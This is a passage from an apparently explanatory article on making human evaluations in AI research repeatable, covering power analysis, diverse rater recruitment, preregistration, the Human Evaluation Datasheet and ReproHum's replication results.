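people per group, where s is the standard deviation between people. Baer and colleagues could not establish whether fully correct explanations helped people more than 85% correct ones. The uncertainty they reported implies an s of about 19 percentage points. Detecting a true difference of 6.5 points, the size they observed, would therefore take about 134 people per group, and they had about 50.

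A power analysis accounts only for chance differences between people from the same population. It would not have predicted the reversed ranking in the second repeat of the fact-checking study, where three raters may have shared an unusual idea of completeness. Recruiting raters from several places would make it less likely that the whole panel shares such an idea.

Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, sample size, exclusion rules and analysis before collecting data. With a preregistration of the chess study by Shymanski and colleagues, readers could have checked that the researchers set the rules for discarding attempts before seeing the results. The teams that repeated the fact-checking study could also have used a preregistration to determine which responses to include in the averages.

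Shimorina and Belz (2022) created the Human Evaluation Datasheet to record the details that other laboratories need to repeat an evaluation. The long questionnaire covers the raters, the instructions, the quality criteria and how researchers turned answers into scores. ReproHum laboratories fill one in for each repeat.

Little direct evidence shows that any of these practices makes results more repeatable. A proper test would assign some studies to use them and others not to, then repeat both groups. ReproHum offers only indirect evidence. Its laboratories worked from the same detailed materials, yet a quarter of the pairs did not keep their original order. Good records let others repeat a study, but they don't ensure that a new panel will understand the question the same way.
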